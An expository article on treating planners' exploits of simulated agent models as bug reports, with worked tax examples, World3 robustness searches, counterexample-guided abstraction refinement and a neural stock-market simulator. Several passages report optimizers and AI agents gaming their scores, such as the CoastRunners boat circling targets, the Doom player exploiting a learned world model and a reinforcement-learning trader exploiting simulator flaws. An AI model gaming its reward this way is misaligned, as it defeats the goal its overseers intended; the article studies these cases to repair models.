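# Using policy optimizers to find and repair errors in simulated agent models

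## How a planner's exploit becomes a bug report

An agent-based simulation is a computer program that imitates a society, a market or an epidemic by imitating its members one at a time. Each simulated person, firm or trader follows a rule for what to do next. The program runs all the rules together, and their interactions produce aggregate outcomes such as prices, unemployment or tax revenue. According to *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023), these simulations appeal to policymakers because they can ask what-if questions in fine local detail before they try anything on real people. The *agent model* is the part of the program that holds the behavioural rules. Most of the rest is bookkeeping, such as who pays whom, what the law is and how long a month lasts.

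A *planner* is any optimizer that searches for a policy that scores well against the simulated agents. The simplest planner tries every policy on a list and keeps the best. When each run of the simulation takes a lot of computation, a planner can instead fit a statistical model to a few runs and use its predicted scores to choose the next one. *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026) does this on an extension of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents roam a grid gathering sugar. A language model can also be the planner, as in *Economic World Model* (2026), where it proposes tax and pension policies, tries them out in a simulated economy and then selects one. On the tax task without an epidemic, it scored about 6 percent higher than a language model that decided without simulating first. That comparison is based on gains in simulated GDP, which carry over to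 a real economy only to the extent that the simulated households and firms behave like real ones.

### Why the search ends up where the model is wrong

Suppose a government wants the income tax rate that raises the most revenue. Its analysts have records for rates up to 40%, which show that people work 1 − 0.5t at tax rate t, where 1 means full time. The analysts build simulated workers who follow this formula at every rate. Revenue is t times hours, or t − 0.5t², which rises until t = 1. So the planner picks a tax of 100% and predicts revenue of 0.50.

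Real workers follow the line up to a tax rate of 40%. Above that, their labor supply is (4/3)(1 − t), where t is the tax rate. This falls to zero at 100%, so the planner's policy would actually raise no revenue.

| Tax rate | Simulated revenue | Real revenue | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.042 |
| 70% | 0.455 | 0.280 | 0.175 |
| 99% | 0.500 | 0.013 | 0.487 |
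| 100% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

The 100% tax is an *exploit*, a policy that scores well in the simulation because the agent model is wrong, and would score worse in reality. The *value gap* is the difference between the two scores. The analysts' line also shows *misspecification*, an error that no choice of the model's parameters removes. No slope would make a straight line match people whose behaviour has a kink in it.

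Bad luck has little to do with this. Write S(p) for the real score of a policy p and e(p) for its value gap, so that the simulated score is S(p) + e(p). Let p̂ be the planner's choice and p\* the policy that is best in reality. The planner chose p̂, so S(p̂) + e(p̂) is at least as large as S(p\*) + e(p\*). Rearranging gives

e(p̂) − e(p\*) ≥ S(p\*) − S(p̂) ≥ 0.

The simulation overestimates the planner's choice by more than it overestimates the truly best policy, and the difference is at least as large as the real loss from not choosing the best policy. In the tax example, the difference is 0.458 and the loss is 0.333. If the simulation were wrong by the same amount for every policy, the planner would still choose correctly. The loss comes from errors that differ between policies, and searching over many policies is a rather good way to find the largest of them. Those errors tend to be largest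 far from the data, and nothing in the score discourages the planner from choosing policies there.

Social policy is also difficult to simulate because people respond to it. Robert Lucas made this argument against the big forecasting models of the day in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and it is now called the Lucas critique. People choose their decision rules to suit the circumstances they expect. A new policy changes those circumstances and therefore the rules, so an equation fitted under the old policy can fail under the new one. One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Existing estimates treated every change in the credit as permanent, but a government fighting a recession wants firms to see the credit as temporary so that they invest before it lapses. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect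 about 4.5 times as large as the permanent-credit method implies. He accepted that the models forecast the next few quarters well, but denied that this was any evidence for their policy simulations. In *ADAGE*, Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) point out that the same objection applies to agent-based simulations with fixed behavioural rules. They propose using simulated agents that learn how to respond to each policy.

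### The repair loop

The natural reaction to a recommended tax of 100% is to cap the rate at something sensible and carry on. The alternative is to treat the recommendation as a bug report. The planner has found an input on which the agent model fails badly, and it is an input that matters, since the failure changed the decision. The *repair loop* puts such reports to use:

1. Run the planner against the agent model and take the policy it returns.
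2. Check that policy against a *reference*, which is whatever decides if a policy is an exploit: new data from people, a trusted simulator, a known fact or an expert's judgment.
3. If the policy is an exploit, repair the agent model.
4. Run the planner again on the repaired model, and go on until its policy does about as well by the reference as it does in the simulation.

Researchers have often done something like this by accident. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes compiled by Joel Lehman and colleagues, groups such cases under the heading "Unintended Debugging". In one, Karl Sims used simulated evolution in the 1990s to design virtual swimming creatures. The physics program accumulated errors when things moved fast, and some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy and unrealistic speeds. After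 Sims fixed this and similar flaws, evolution produced ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Other researchers have used search with the stated aim of breaking a model.

### Fault, false assumption or discovery

Sims could see at a glance that something was wrong. The second step of the loop is much harder with a surprising economic policy, because the surprise may have any of three causes. The program may contain a coding fault, so that it doesn't do what its author meant. It may do exactly what its author meant but rest on a false assumption about how people behave. Or the program and its assumptions may both be sound, and the planner may have found something the author didn't know, in which case a "repair" would discard a valid finding.

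Coding faults can be very hard to notice. Zhang, Nie and Zhao (2026), in *Metric Aggregation Divergence*, inspected EpidemiOptim, a published toolbox for optimizing epidemic policy, and found that it calculates a policy's cost one way during the search and another way when it selects the best policy. They rebuilt that structure around a simple epidemic model and ran it 500 times. Nothing crashed, and each stage was internally consistent, but in 64.2% of the runs the two calculations gave different best policies. The policies differed mostly in how early to begin near-maximal suppression of the disease. When every stage used one shared calculation, these differences disappeared.

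*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a case from the video game Doom that involved a false assumption about behaviour. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the game, then trained an artificial player entirely inside the imitation. The player found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters from ever shooting a fireball. Sometimes a fireball began to form and then went out. The network had learned the monsters' behaviour incorrectly; the error was not a typing mistake. The player's odd movements led to situations far from the training data, where the network's predictions were least accurate.

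The discovery in Dharna and colleagues' collection at first looked just as suspicious. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that searched through simulated optics experiments for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. Krenn allowed it two sources of photon pairs, each able to produce three dimensions of entanglement, and assumed the maximum was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later the program had found a design with ten. Krenn needed several days of discussion with his adviser, Anton Zeilinger, to see that the design was sound. The program had found a technique from an early 1990s experiment unknown to Krenn, and the idea behind it turned out to apply to many other experiments.

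These cases look alike in the output because in each one the run finishes, the score is high and the policy is strange. More runs do not help tell them apart, since every run repeats the same code and assumptions. Someone has to compare the program with what its author intended to recognize a coding fault, and with how people actually behave to recognize a false assumption. The simulation contains neither the author's intention nor the people, so the loop needs a reference from outside.

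Faults in ordinary software are often easier to recognise than exploits. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. A crash has what the paper calls an implicit oracle, because it is a fault whatever the program is for. An exploit has no implicit oracle, because its one conspicuous feature is an excellent score, which a success would also have. Scientific programs generally share some of this difficulty, because people write them to find answers that nobody has yet. In the review *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), 30% of the studies covered reported difficulty in knowing what the correct output was, and the usual solutions included experimental results, measurements and professional judgment.

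Each of those has weaknesses as a reference for policy. Judgment takes little effort and is often enough. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes a search for underground rock layouts that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions. The winning layouts scored very well, but a specialist dismissed them on sight as chaotic piles of rock. Specialists can also be wrong, though, as Krenn was when he felt sure that ten dimensions were out of reach.

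Measurement is more trustworthy, provided that somebody measures the right thing. In *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shop that keeps placing its usual order and sells out. The retailer learns that everything in stock sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold as well. Years of data gathered under the current policy can therefore fail to reveal the error that matters. Someone has to try the untried action, and Parikh and colleagues prove that this can't be done without risking a loss, because every trial loses value if nothing has changed and the untried action is worse.

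Surprises caused by a badly chosen reward are separate from these, because no reference on behaviour can fix them. Dharna and colleagues describe an artificial player in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets, and beat the average human score by 20 percent without finishing the race. The game worked as its makers intended. A better model of the other boats would have changed nothing, because the fault was in using the score to measure what the researchers wanted.

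### Point patches and structural repairs

At a tax of 100% (t = 1), the analysts can use a known fact, or something close to one, as the reference. People don't work for no pay, so hours worked are zero.

The analysts could correct only that one number in the simulation, which is called a *point patch*. The planner then moves to 99%, where it again predicts revenue of about 0.50, although the true figure is 0.013. When the analysts patch 99%, the planner moves to 98%. If it considers rates in steps of one percentage point, it takes 58 patches, from 100% down to 43%, before the planner settles on the true best rate of 50%, which yields revenue of 0.333. The planner had already proposed 50% on its 51st run, but the simulation still predicted 0.370 at 49%, so it took seven more patches before the planner returned to 50%.

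A *structural repair* changes the behavioural assumption that produced the exploit. Here, the assumption was that one straight line describes hours at every rate. The analysts keep that line up to 40%, where records support it, and draw a second segment from there down to zero hours at 100%. The second segment, (4/3)(1 − t), exactly matches real workers' behaviour. The planner then goes immediately to 50% and correctly predicts 0.333.

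*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts a case in which researchers gave up on patching a model one exploit at a time. William Punch and a group of physicists were using simulated evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model rated as superb. They patched the model to forbid this, but the next run produced another superb result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

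The structural repair looks very good by comparison, but the example favours it. The real workers happen to change their behaviour at 40%, exactly where the records stop, and to do so linearly. Without these coincidences, three things about the loop are in doubt.

One is *convergence*, meaning whether the loop ends and whether it ends at a good policy. With 101 possible rates and a reliable reference, point patches must end eventually. If the rate could be any number, they never would, because there would always be an unpatched rate just below the last patched one. Structural repairs can instead end too soon. Suppose real workers had kept to the old line up to 60% and then dropped off in a straight line to zero at 100%. After the same repair, the planner picks 50% and predicts revenue of 0.333, but the real revenue is 0.375. The analysts add this observation and redraw the second segment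 from there. The planner picks 50% again, and its prediction is now exact. With no exploit left, the loop ends, even though a 60% tax would have raised 0.42. The loop catches errors that make a policy look too good, but it misses errors that make a policy look too bad, because the planner avoids those policies and nobody checks a policy it never proposes.

Repairs can also *overfit to the planner*, meaning that they stop the planner used in the loop but leave exploits that other planners find, or that they spoil the model elsewhere. For example, if the planner tries only multiples of 10%, six point patches bring it to 50%, with the right prediction, and the model looks sound. But a planner that works in steps of 1% returns a tax of 99% on the same model. The analysts could also have spoiled the model elsewhere by answering the first exploit with a single new line from full-time work at no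 tax to zero hours at 100%. That also brings the planner to 50%, the right answer, but the simulated workers now work 0.6 of full time at a tax of 40%, where the government's records show 0.8.

Counting 58 point patches against one structural repair doesn't settle which approach takes less effort. Each point patch requires checking the simulation against the reference. Known facts are enough for this check at a 100% tax rate, but not at 70%, where the simulation predicts revenue of 0.455. The direct way to check that prediction is to tax people at 70%, which would raise only 0.280, less than the 0.320 the government already collects at 40%. A structural repair avoids most of these trials, but someone must first think of the right new assumption, and nobody can predict how long that will take.

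## Two earlier forms of the method: breaking World3 and refining program models

Two earlier methods include most of the steps in the repair loop. In the 1990s John Miller, a social scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, used a search algorithm to try to break the conclusions of World3, a simulation of the global economy. The method found weaknesses, but the modeller had to repair them. In 2000, computer scientists working on circuit verification published a loop that finds errors in its model, repairs them without human help, and provably terminates.

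### Searching for the inputs that break World3

World3 is the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book about how long population and industry could keep growing on a finite planet. Its equations track totals for five sectors (population, capital, agriculture, resources and pollution) rather than individual agents. They still contain assumptions about how people behave, such as how the birth rate depends on living standards. The modellers drew many of the relationships as curves through a few tabulated points. Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026), in *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*, count 53 such curves.

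The simulation runs from 1900 to 2100. In the standard run, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, nonrenewable resources run out by the middle of the 21st century, and industry, food and population then fall steeply. Doubling the initial resources doesn't help, because the extra industry produces enough pollution to end growth a few decades later. The prediction of overshoot and collapse made the book famous, so it is important to know whether it depends on the model's particular numbers.

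The usual way to test a simulation model is to change one parameter, rerun the model, restore the parameter and move on to the next. Miller (1998), in *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, argued that traditional tests work poorly on models with many parameters and nonlinear interactions. He proposed searching automatically for changes that overturn the model's conclusions.

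To set up such a search, a tester has to express the conclusion as a number. For World3, this could be the population in 2100, which is small if there is a collapse. The tester also decides how far each parameter may move, say 10% either way, so that the search can't succeed by relying on absurd assumptions. A genetic algorithm then creates a few dozen random settings of the parameters within those ranges and runs the simulation once for each. It drops the settings that weakened the conclusion least, makes new ones by mixing the values of two survivors and changing a few at random, and repeats the process for many rounds.

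A toy model shows why it helps to change several parameters at once. Suppose growth would reach five limits after 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108 years, and stops at the first, in year 100. Each limit can be moved up to 10% later. Moving the first alone delays the end of growth by only two years, because the second limit then applies, and moving any other alone does nothing. Testing the limits one at a time therefore finds a delay of at most two years, but moving all five delays the end by ten. The genetic algorithm can find that combination because it builds on changes that have already worked. Once the first limit has moved, moving the second adds another two years, as does moving each later limit in turn.

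Trying every combination would also find it, but this is practical only for a small model. Testing v values for each of p parameters takes v^p runs, according to the manual of OpenModelica, an open-source simulation environment. Two values for each of 50 parameters would take more than a quadrillion runs, compared with 100 for testing the parameters one at a time. A genetic algorithm needs far fewer runs than trying every combination, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst case. If all five limits in the toy model were exactly 100 years, changing fewer than five of them would gain nothing, so the search would have no partial improvements to build on. Failing to break a model is therefore rather weak evidence that the model is sound.

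The search succeeded on World3. Miller reports small but powerful nonlinear effects and suggests that they may mark weak points in the original model. In *Towards an OpenModelica-based sensitivity analysis platform including optimization-driven strategies*, Danós, Pop and colleagues (2017) later ran a similar test with a different optimizer. They found a far from obvious set of parameters where small changes strongly altered World3's key variables.

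The same approach works on agent-based simulations. Artificial Anasazi simulates the farming households that lived in an Arizona valley until about 1300, and researchers compare its population with the archaeological record. In *Evolutionary Robustness Checking in the Artificial Anasazi Model* (2010), Forrest Stonedahl and Uri Wilensky started from parameter values that fitted the record and used a genetic algorithm to vary several of them at once within a 10% range. These changes produced dramatically different histories. Earlier tests, which varied one parameter at a time, could not have detected such interactions between parameters. Stonedahl and Wilensky also found a small coding error in the program.

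### Fragile conclusions and wrong ones

A conclusion that breaks under small changes may still be right. In the toy model, if each limit is equally likely to be 10% further off or 10% nearer, all five are further off only once in 32 times. The search finds an extreme case but doesn't estimate how rare it is. It also doesn't show what to repair. The parameters may need more careful measurement, or an equation may have the wrong form. The real world may also be just as sensitive as the model, in which case the model needs no repair and nobody should have trusted a single forecast from it.

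A conclusion can also be robust and wrong. In the earlier tax example, simulated workers put in 1 − 0.5t of full time at tax rate t, and the government's planner recommends a tax of 100%. This recommendation seems fairly robust, since it stays between 91% and 100% when a tester changes the slope of 0.5 by up to 10% either way. But a 91% tax would really raise only 0.11, while a 50% tax would raise 0.333. The error is the assumption that work falls in a straight line as the tax rises, and a search over policies exposes it immediately by proposing a tax of 100%.

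Costa-Alves and colleagues searched over policies in World3 after fitting its constants to historical data. For each decade up to 2100, they used an optimizer to set how industrial output was divided among agriculture, services, consumption and new industrial capital. The two objectives were high human welfare and a small ecological footprint. Whichever objective they favoured, investment in industry was lower under the optimized policies than in the model's business-as-usual run. One policy between the two extremes achieved about half of the possible reduction in footprint and kept more than nine-tenths of the welfare.

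They don't offer this as practical advice, since they consider World3 too crude for that. No policy halted the decline in resources, which is the interesting result for anyone who wants to repair the model. World3 treats resources as a single stock that can only fall, and it gives industry no way to replace one resource with another. But measured reserves grew over the historical period because discovery outpaced extraction. The search therefore exposed an error that makes policies look worse than they are, a kind the repair loop normally misses. It was visible only because every optimized policy failed in the same way, a pattern that a person has to notice.

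The historical fit revealed further gaps. Simulated industrial output per person grew more slowly than the data after the 2000s, which Costa-Alves and colleagues attribute to a fixed ratio of capital to output and the absence of productivity growth. The data also couldn't determine how strongly pollution raises mortality, because pollution had stayed below the level at which it affects mortality in the model. A planner that weighs industry against pollution may well depend on that number. Fitting the 53 curves as well would give the model more freedom, but Costa-Alves and colleagues warn that this risks overfitting because few of the variables have verified data. They suggest several repairs but don't carry them out, so the loop stops after one pass.

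### Repairing a simplified program

A model checker is a program that tests whether a property of a circuit or another program always holds by examining every state the system can reach. If the property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates it. Checking large systems is hard because the number of states multiplies with every component. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combined states. By 1991 researchers could store states compactly enough to verify some examples with more than 10^120 states, but they still couldn't verify large industrial designs.

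Engineers therefore check a simplified model that lumps many states together. Simplifying creates errors of its own. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, published a method in 2000 for finding and removing the errors that matter:

1. Group together states that the conditions in the program don't distinguish. Connect two groups if any state in one can lead to any state in the other.
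2. Run the model checker on the groups. If the property holds, stop, because it also holds for the real program.
3. If there is a counterexample, trace it through the real program. If the program can follow it, stop and report a genuine fault.
4. If the program can't follow it, split the group where the trace failed and go back to step 2.

A positive result in step 2 is reliable because of how step 1 connects the groups. The simplified model contains every run of the program, and it may contain others. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, the longer 2003 account by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, describes this as keeping the error one-sided. Checking the model can produce false alarms, which the paper calls spurious counterexamples, but it can't miss a real fault.

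Their simplest example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to check is that the light always turns red again. Suppose the simplified model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Since green leads to yellow, "go" can lead back to itself, and the model checker returns a run in which the light never leaves "go". The real light spends at most two steps there before turning red, so this run is a false alarm. Splitting "go" into green and yellow removes it.

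With only three states, that repair restores the full model and saves nothing. Another of their examples has 12 states in four groups: 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12. Suppose reaching the last group would be a fault, and the model checker returns a run through all four groups in order. To test the run, the algorithm takes the real starting states in the first group and follows the program forward, keeping at each step only the states in the next group on the run. This gives {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {9}, and then no states.

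So the program can get as far as state 9 and no further. The simplified model connects the third group to the last only because state 7 leads there, and the run never reaches state 7. The repair must put 7 and 9 in different groups. State 8 can go with either, since the run doesn't reach it and it doesn't lead to the last group. The algorithm puts it with 7. The model now has five groups instead of four, still far fewer than 12 states, and the false run is gone.

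A point patch would have forbidden only that sequence of groups. Patching one sequence at a time could go on forever, because a program with loops can have infinitely many sequences. Splitting the group removes every false run that arrives at state 9 and leaves from state 7 as if they were the same state. The other groups stay as they were.

Ideally, each split would add as few groups as possible. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient split is NP-hard, so the computation can become unmanageable as the problem grows. Their algorithm instead quickly finds a split that may be finer than necessary. It can still make smaller changes to the model than Robert Kurshan's earlier method, which could only leave a variable out or restore it completely.

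The most demanding test was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. The company's engineers had already reduced 61,500 lines of design code to about 10,600 by hand, but two leading model checkers still failed to verify the result. The new method simplified 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, made three refinements and found a previously unknown bug. On a smaller design, a PCI bus, it cut running time by about three quarters compared with a more conventional simplification.

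### Why the loop ends for programs

The method terminates because each repair splits at least one group, and every group must contain at least one state. Twelve states in four groups allow at most eight repairs. After eight, each state would have its own group, the simplified model would match the program exactly, and false alarms would be impossible. The loop must therefore end with a proof or a genuine counterexample, as long as any violation of the property is a finite path or a path that ends in a loop. Even an endless run can be checked in finitely many steps, because a program with finitely many states eventually returns to one it has already visited.

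This guarantee does little to ensure that the method is fast. The Fujitsu design had about 500 latches, each of which stores a 0 or a 1, so it had up to 2^500 states, a number with 151 digits. Under the proof, the method could need almost that many repairs. In the experiment, three were enough. This result covers only one design, but it is very encouraging because it suggests that most of the detail had no bearing on the property.

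The loop also ends with the right answer, which a repair loop for an agent model need not do. The difference is the one-sided error. An agent model would share this advantage if it never scored a policy below its real score, so that the value gap e(p) was never negative. For the planner's choice p̂ and the truly best policy p\*, the loss from following the planner would then satisfy

S(p\*) − S(p̂) ≤ e(p̂) − e(p\*) ≤ e(p̂).

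The loss is at most the value gap of the planner's chosen policy, which the reference measures. Once that gap is zero, no better policy exists. In the tax example, the original straight line never underestimated work, so point patches eventually led to the best tax. The structural repair could stop too soon because it could underestimate work.

Analysts could try to build an agent model that is always optimistic, but checking it would take many tests. Suppose people work 0.8 of full time at a 40% tax, and the analysts assume only that they work no more than that at higher rates. The model then predicts revenue of 0.8t at every untried rate t above 40%. The planner proposes 100%, then 99%, then 98%, and so on, and the government would have to check 59 rates before it could be sure that 50% was best.

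A model checker can work through many failed proposals because it tests each one by calculation on the program itself. The program is an exact reference, so a check gives the same answer every time, and a failed check harms nobody. When the check relies on data about people, noise can make it pass a policy that exploits a model error or reject a sound one, and any guarantee has to allow for that. People may also change their behaviour in response to the policy, as Lucas argued, whereas a circuit design stays the same throughout the refinement loop.

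The repairs to an agent model also have no natural end. The most detailed possible model of a finite program is the program itself, but a modeller who has divided workers by income can go on to divide them by age, debt or what their neighbours earn, and can also change the form of every rule. The process would be certain to end if someone listed 1,000 candidate rules of behaviour and discarded each one that the reference contradicts, but if none of the rules were right, the list could end up empty.

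## A simulated stock market: trading strategies that exposed unrealistic traders

Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, carried out much of the repair loop on a simulated stock market. The agent model was a neural network that simulated every other trader, and the planner was a trading strategy that tried to make a profit. Three strategies that they designed by hand made money too easily. A trader trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) rediscovered two of them. Coletta and colleagues then built three repaired versions of the network and replayed two of the strategies on them. Neither strategy made money any longer. They didn't train a new trader against the repaired versions, so it is unknown what one would have found.

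### One network in place of all other traders

Most stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through a *limit order book*. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell some number of shares at a stated price or better. It stays in the book until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. Suppose the highest offer to buy (the best bid) is $98 per share, and the lowest offer to sell (the best ask) is 20 shares at $100 each. A market order to buy 40 shares takes those 20 and another 20 at $101. If more shares remain at $101, that becomes the best ask, so the spread between the best bid and ask grows from $2 to $3, and the midprice halfway between them rises from $99 to $99.50.

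The effect of a new order depends on how other traders respond, so a simulator has to supply that response. The most common method, market replay, feeds in the historical orders as if the new order had never arrived. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, call this lack of response a key weakness. They describe an alternative that uses a population of simulated traders who do respond, but then it is unclear whether the market is realistic. Public records don't show which trader placed which order, so modellers can't fit each simulated trader to a real one.

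Coletta, Moulin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data*, avoided modelling individuals at all. They trained a single network, later named LOBGAN, to produce the next order that the market as a whole would place. In the 2023 version, nine numbers describe the state of the market:

- the *imbalance*, or buy orders as a share of all waiting orders, at the best prices and over the best five price levels;
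- the total volume of waiting orders at the same two depths;
- the spread;
- the price change over the last event in the book and over the last 50;
- the balance between buying and selling in the trades of the last minute and the last five minutes.

The network receives the last 30 seconds of these values, plus random noise so that its output varies. It returns an order with a type, a side (buy or sell), a size and a distance from the current best price. The exchange program processes the order and updates the nine numbers, and the network then produces the next order.

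During training, the network learns to generate orders that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The 2022 experiments used three or four days of Nasdaq data per stock. The network also had to continue from its own earlier orders during training, because small errors could otherwise build up until the simulated market became absurd.

### Two kinds of realism

Coletta and colleagues distinguish *realism in isolation*, where a simulator's output looks like a real market when the simulator runs alone, from *interactive realism*, where the simulator also reacts realistically when an outside trader places orders.

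Until then, researchers had chosen between such models mainly by their realism in isolation. They used statistical checks like those in *Get Real* (2019), which compare features of simulated and real markets such as how returns vary, how wide the spread is and how long an order waits. LOBGAN did well on these checks. In the 2022 paper, its returns were closer to the historical ones than those of a simulator with more than 5,000 hand-written traders. But market replay gets a perfect result on any such check because its output is the historical data, even though it doesn't react to anyone.

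The checks also cover only the situations that the network creates itself. A trader seeking a profit can create others and keep the market in them. A pattern that gives accurate forecasts can also produce wrong responses to a trader's orders. In real data, the price often rises soon after buy orders outnumber sell orders. A network that has learned this pattern will forecast well, but its nine inputs don't distinguish between buy orders from a hundred investors and buy orders from one trader trying to raise the price. Lucas made a similar criticism of equations that forecast well but fail when the policy changes.

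LOBGAN had passed some interactive tests too. In the 2022 paper, a simulated buyer bought heavily for half an hour, and the price rose more when the buyer bought more, as it should. In 2023, another buyer placed market orders for five minutes. The price rose and then fell back to about two-thirds of its peak increase, which agrees with studies of real trades. Both buyers followed fixed instructions and were not optimized to find the network's mistakes.

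The first sign of a problem came when a buyer kept a large limit order at the best bid for five minutes, and the price moved more than it had in response to market orders. Large limit orders do move real prices, but Coletta and colleagues didn't expect them to have a greater effect than market orders.

To find out why, they ran 60 simulations of 20 minutes each, then repeated them with one of the network's inputs held at an unusually low or high value. The order book still changed as usual, so only the network's information about it was false. Holding the volume or price-change inputs fixed made no meaningful difference. When the imbalance at the best prices was held at 0.91, the price drifted upwards, partly because the network placed more market orders to buy, so anyone who could raise the imbalance cheaply could push up the price.

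### Three strategies and the faults they exposed

Every strategy in the 2023 paper starts with no shares, and at the end it sells any shares it holds or buys back any it has sold short. Its final profit is therefore all cash and doesn't depend on an estimate of what unsold shares are worth.

The simplest strategy is a naive market maker. A market maker offers to buy slightly below the current price and to sell slightly above it, and earns the difference whenever both orders go through. The main danger is that only one side trades. A market maker who has bought a lot of shares loses money if the price then falls, which tends to happen when the sellers were better informed. Real market makers adjust their prices to limit this risk. The naive version kept buy and sell orders of equal size at equal distances from the current price, and every five seconds it replaced orders that the market had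 moved away from.

The strategy made steady profits at a range of distances from the best prices. At the best prices themselves, it traded so often that it built up a large holding and lost money getting rid of it. Coletta and colleagues conclude that the simulated traders were too easy to make money from, but they don't trace the profits to a particular input.

The imbalance strategy keeps an order to buy 200 shares one tick (the smallest price step) below the best bid, and an order to sell 20 shares one tick above the best ask. The extra buy orders raise the imbalance, and the strategy exploits the network's tendency to push up the price in response. It accumulates shares as they gain value, then sells them all with a market order after ten minutes. The sale pushes the price down again, but the strategy loses less from this than it has gained.

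The small sell order matters because, without it, the strategy buys too many shares and the price rises too fast for other buy orders to gather near the best bid. This makes the final sale expensive. A related strategy pushed up the price by buying with market orders, which raised the network's measure of recent buying, but the final sale cost more than the strategy had gained. The network responded strongly to both strategies, but only the one using limit orders was cheap enough to be profitable.

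The third strategy exploits how the simulator turns the network's output into prices. The network outputs a distance from the best price on the same side, rather than a price in dollars. Training is more stable with distances because they stay in a similar range from day to day, while prices drift. Suppose the best ask is $101 and the network outputs a distance of one dollar, which produces a sell order at $102. If a trader first offers a few shares at $99, the same output produces a sell order at $100.

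So one small sell order can lower the prices of all new sell orders. The strategy keeps such an order in place and sells a larger amount, 300 shares at a time, a fixed distance from the best ask. It sells shares it doesn't own and buys them back after the price falls. The strategy was profitable at various distances. The simulation's code worked as intended. The error was the assumption that traders set their prices relative to the current best price, regardless of who set it or how few shares are on offer there.

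### A trader that learned the exploits

A person who has studied the network can design strategies like these, but it is more worrying if a learning algorithm finds them while it is supposed to be learning to trade. Coletta and colleagues trained one to check whether this would happen. They gave it only two inputs, its current holding of shares and the spread, so that it would learn quickly and not just memorize patterns in the data.

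At each step, the market maker chose one of 15 actions. Five placed a buy order and a sell order at equal distances from the best price, between one and five ticks away. Four placed them at unequal distances, such as two ticks away for the buy order and five for the sell order. These nine were adapted from *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an earlier attempt to train a market maker. The other six placed an order on one side only, at one, two or three ticks.

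The trader learned a mixture of the first two exploits. When the spread was wide, it behaved like the naive market maker. When it held many shares, it placed a large buy order two ticks from the best bid and a sell order five ticks from the best ask, which pushed up the value of those shares. When it had sold shares it didn't own, it placed only a large sell order to push the price down.

This confirms that an ordinary learning algorithm will exploit the simulator without being told to. It is weaker evidence of how many exploits exist, because a planner can only find bugs that its actions let it reach. All 15 actions place orders at least one tick behind the best price, so the trader could not use the third exploit, which requires placing a small order inside the spread.

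### Don't some simple strategies make money?

Market making is profitable in real markets, so a profitable market maker in the simulation isn't necessarily evidence of an error. Coletta and colleagues accept this, but object that the profits required so little skill. If a strategy that never adjusts its prices could make steady money in a real market, competing firms would presumably have noticed it.

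That is a judgment, because nobody ran the naive market maker on a real exchange to measure its value gap. The case against the other two strategies is stronger because it doesn't rest on profit alone. In one, a single small sell order lowered the price of every later sell order, and it's hard to believe that a real market would react that way. The case against the imbalance strategy falls between these two, because large limit orders do affect real prices and the doubt is about how much.

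A simple strategy based on imbalance can also look better in a simulation than it is. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) tested a strategy that buys when buy orders heavily outweigh sell orders and sells in the opposite case. The signal is real, but every fast trader can see it. In their data, about a quarter of events followed the previous one too quickly to be a reaction to it, and many of these look like several firms racing to act on the same signal. Their simulator therefore cancels the strategy's trade if another event occurs within about 29 millionths of a second, the time its order would take to arrive.

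Even so, profits grew with the number of shares the strategy was allowed to hold. The growth levelled off earlier when the simulator included the effect of the strategy's own trades on the price. A second strategy, based on a slower signal, showed the difference more clearly. Its profit kept rising with the size of its holdings when the simulator ignored its effect on the price, but flattened or fell when the simulator included it. A simple strategy that makes some money may therefore be realistic, but profit that keeps growing however much the strategy trades is more suspicious.

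Coletta and colleagues would rather have a simulator that is too hard than one that is too easy when they can't tell which they have. Traders similarly assume their orders will go through at slightly worse prices than the recorded ones. In the earlier notation, a simulator that is never too easy has a value gap e(p) of zero or less for every strategy p. The real profit S(p) is then at least as large as the simulated profit S(p) + e(p), so a strategy that makes money in the simulation also makes money in reality.

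The loop for checking programs needed the opposite, a model that was never too pessimistic. Its false alarms wasted only computing time, whereas a false alarm in trading costs real money. Traders who choose a hard simulator avoid such losses, but they may reject good strategies without ever finding out.

### Three repaired versions

Coletta and colleagues drew four diagnoses from the exploits:

- The network's inputs give it too narrow a view of the market.
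- It relies too heavily on a few of those inputs.
- It never meets an outside trader during training, so it doesn't learn how to respond to the unusual situations that one can create.
- The simulator prices new orders relative to a best price that a single small order can change.

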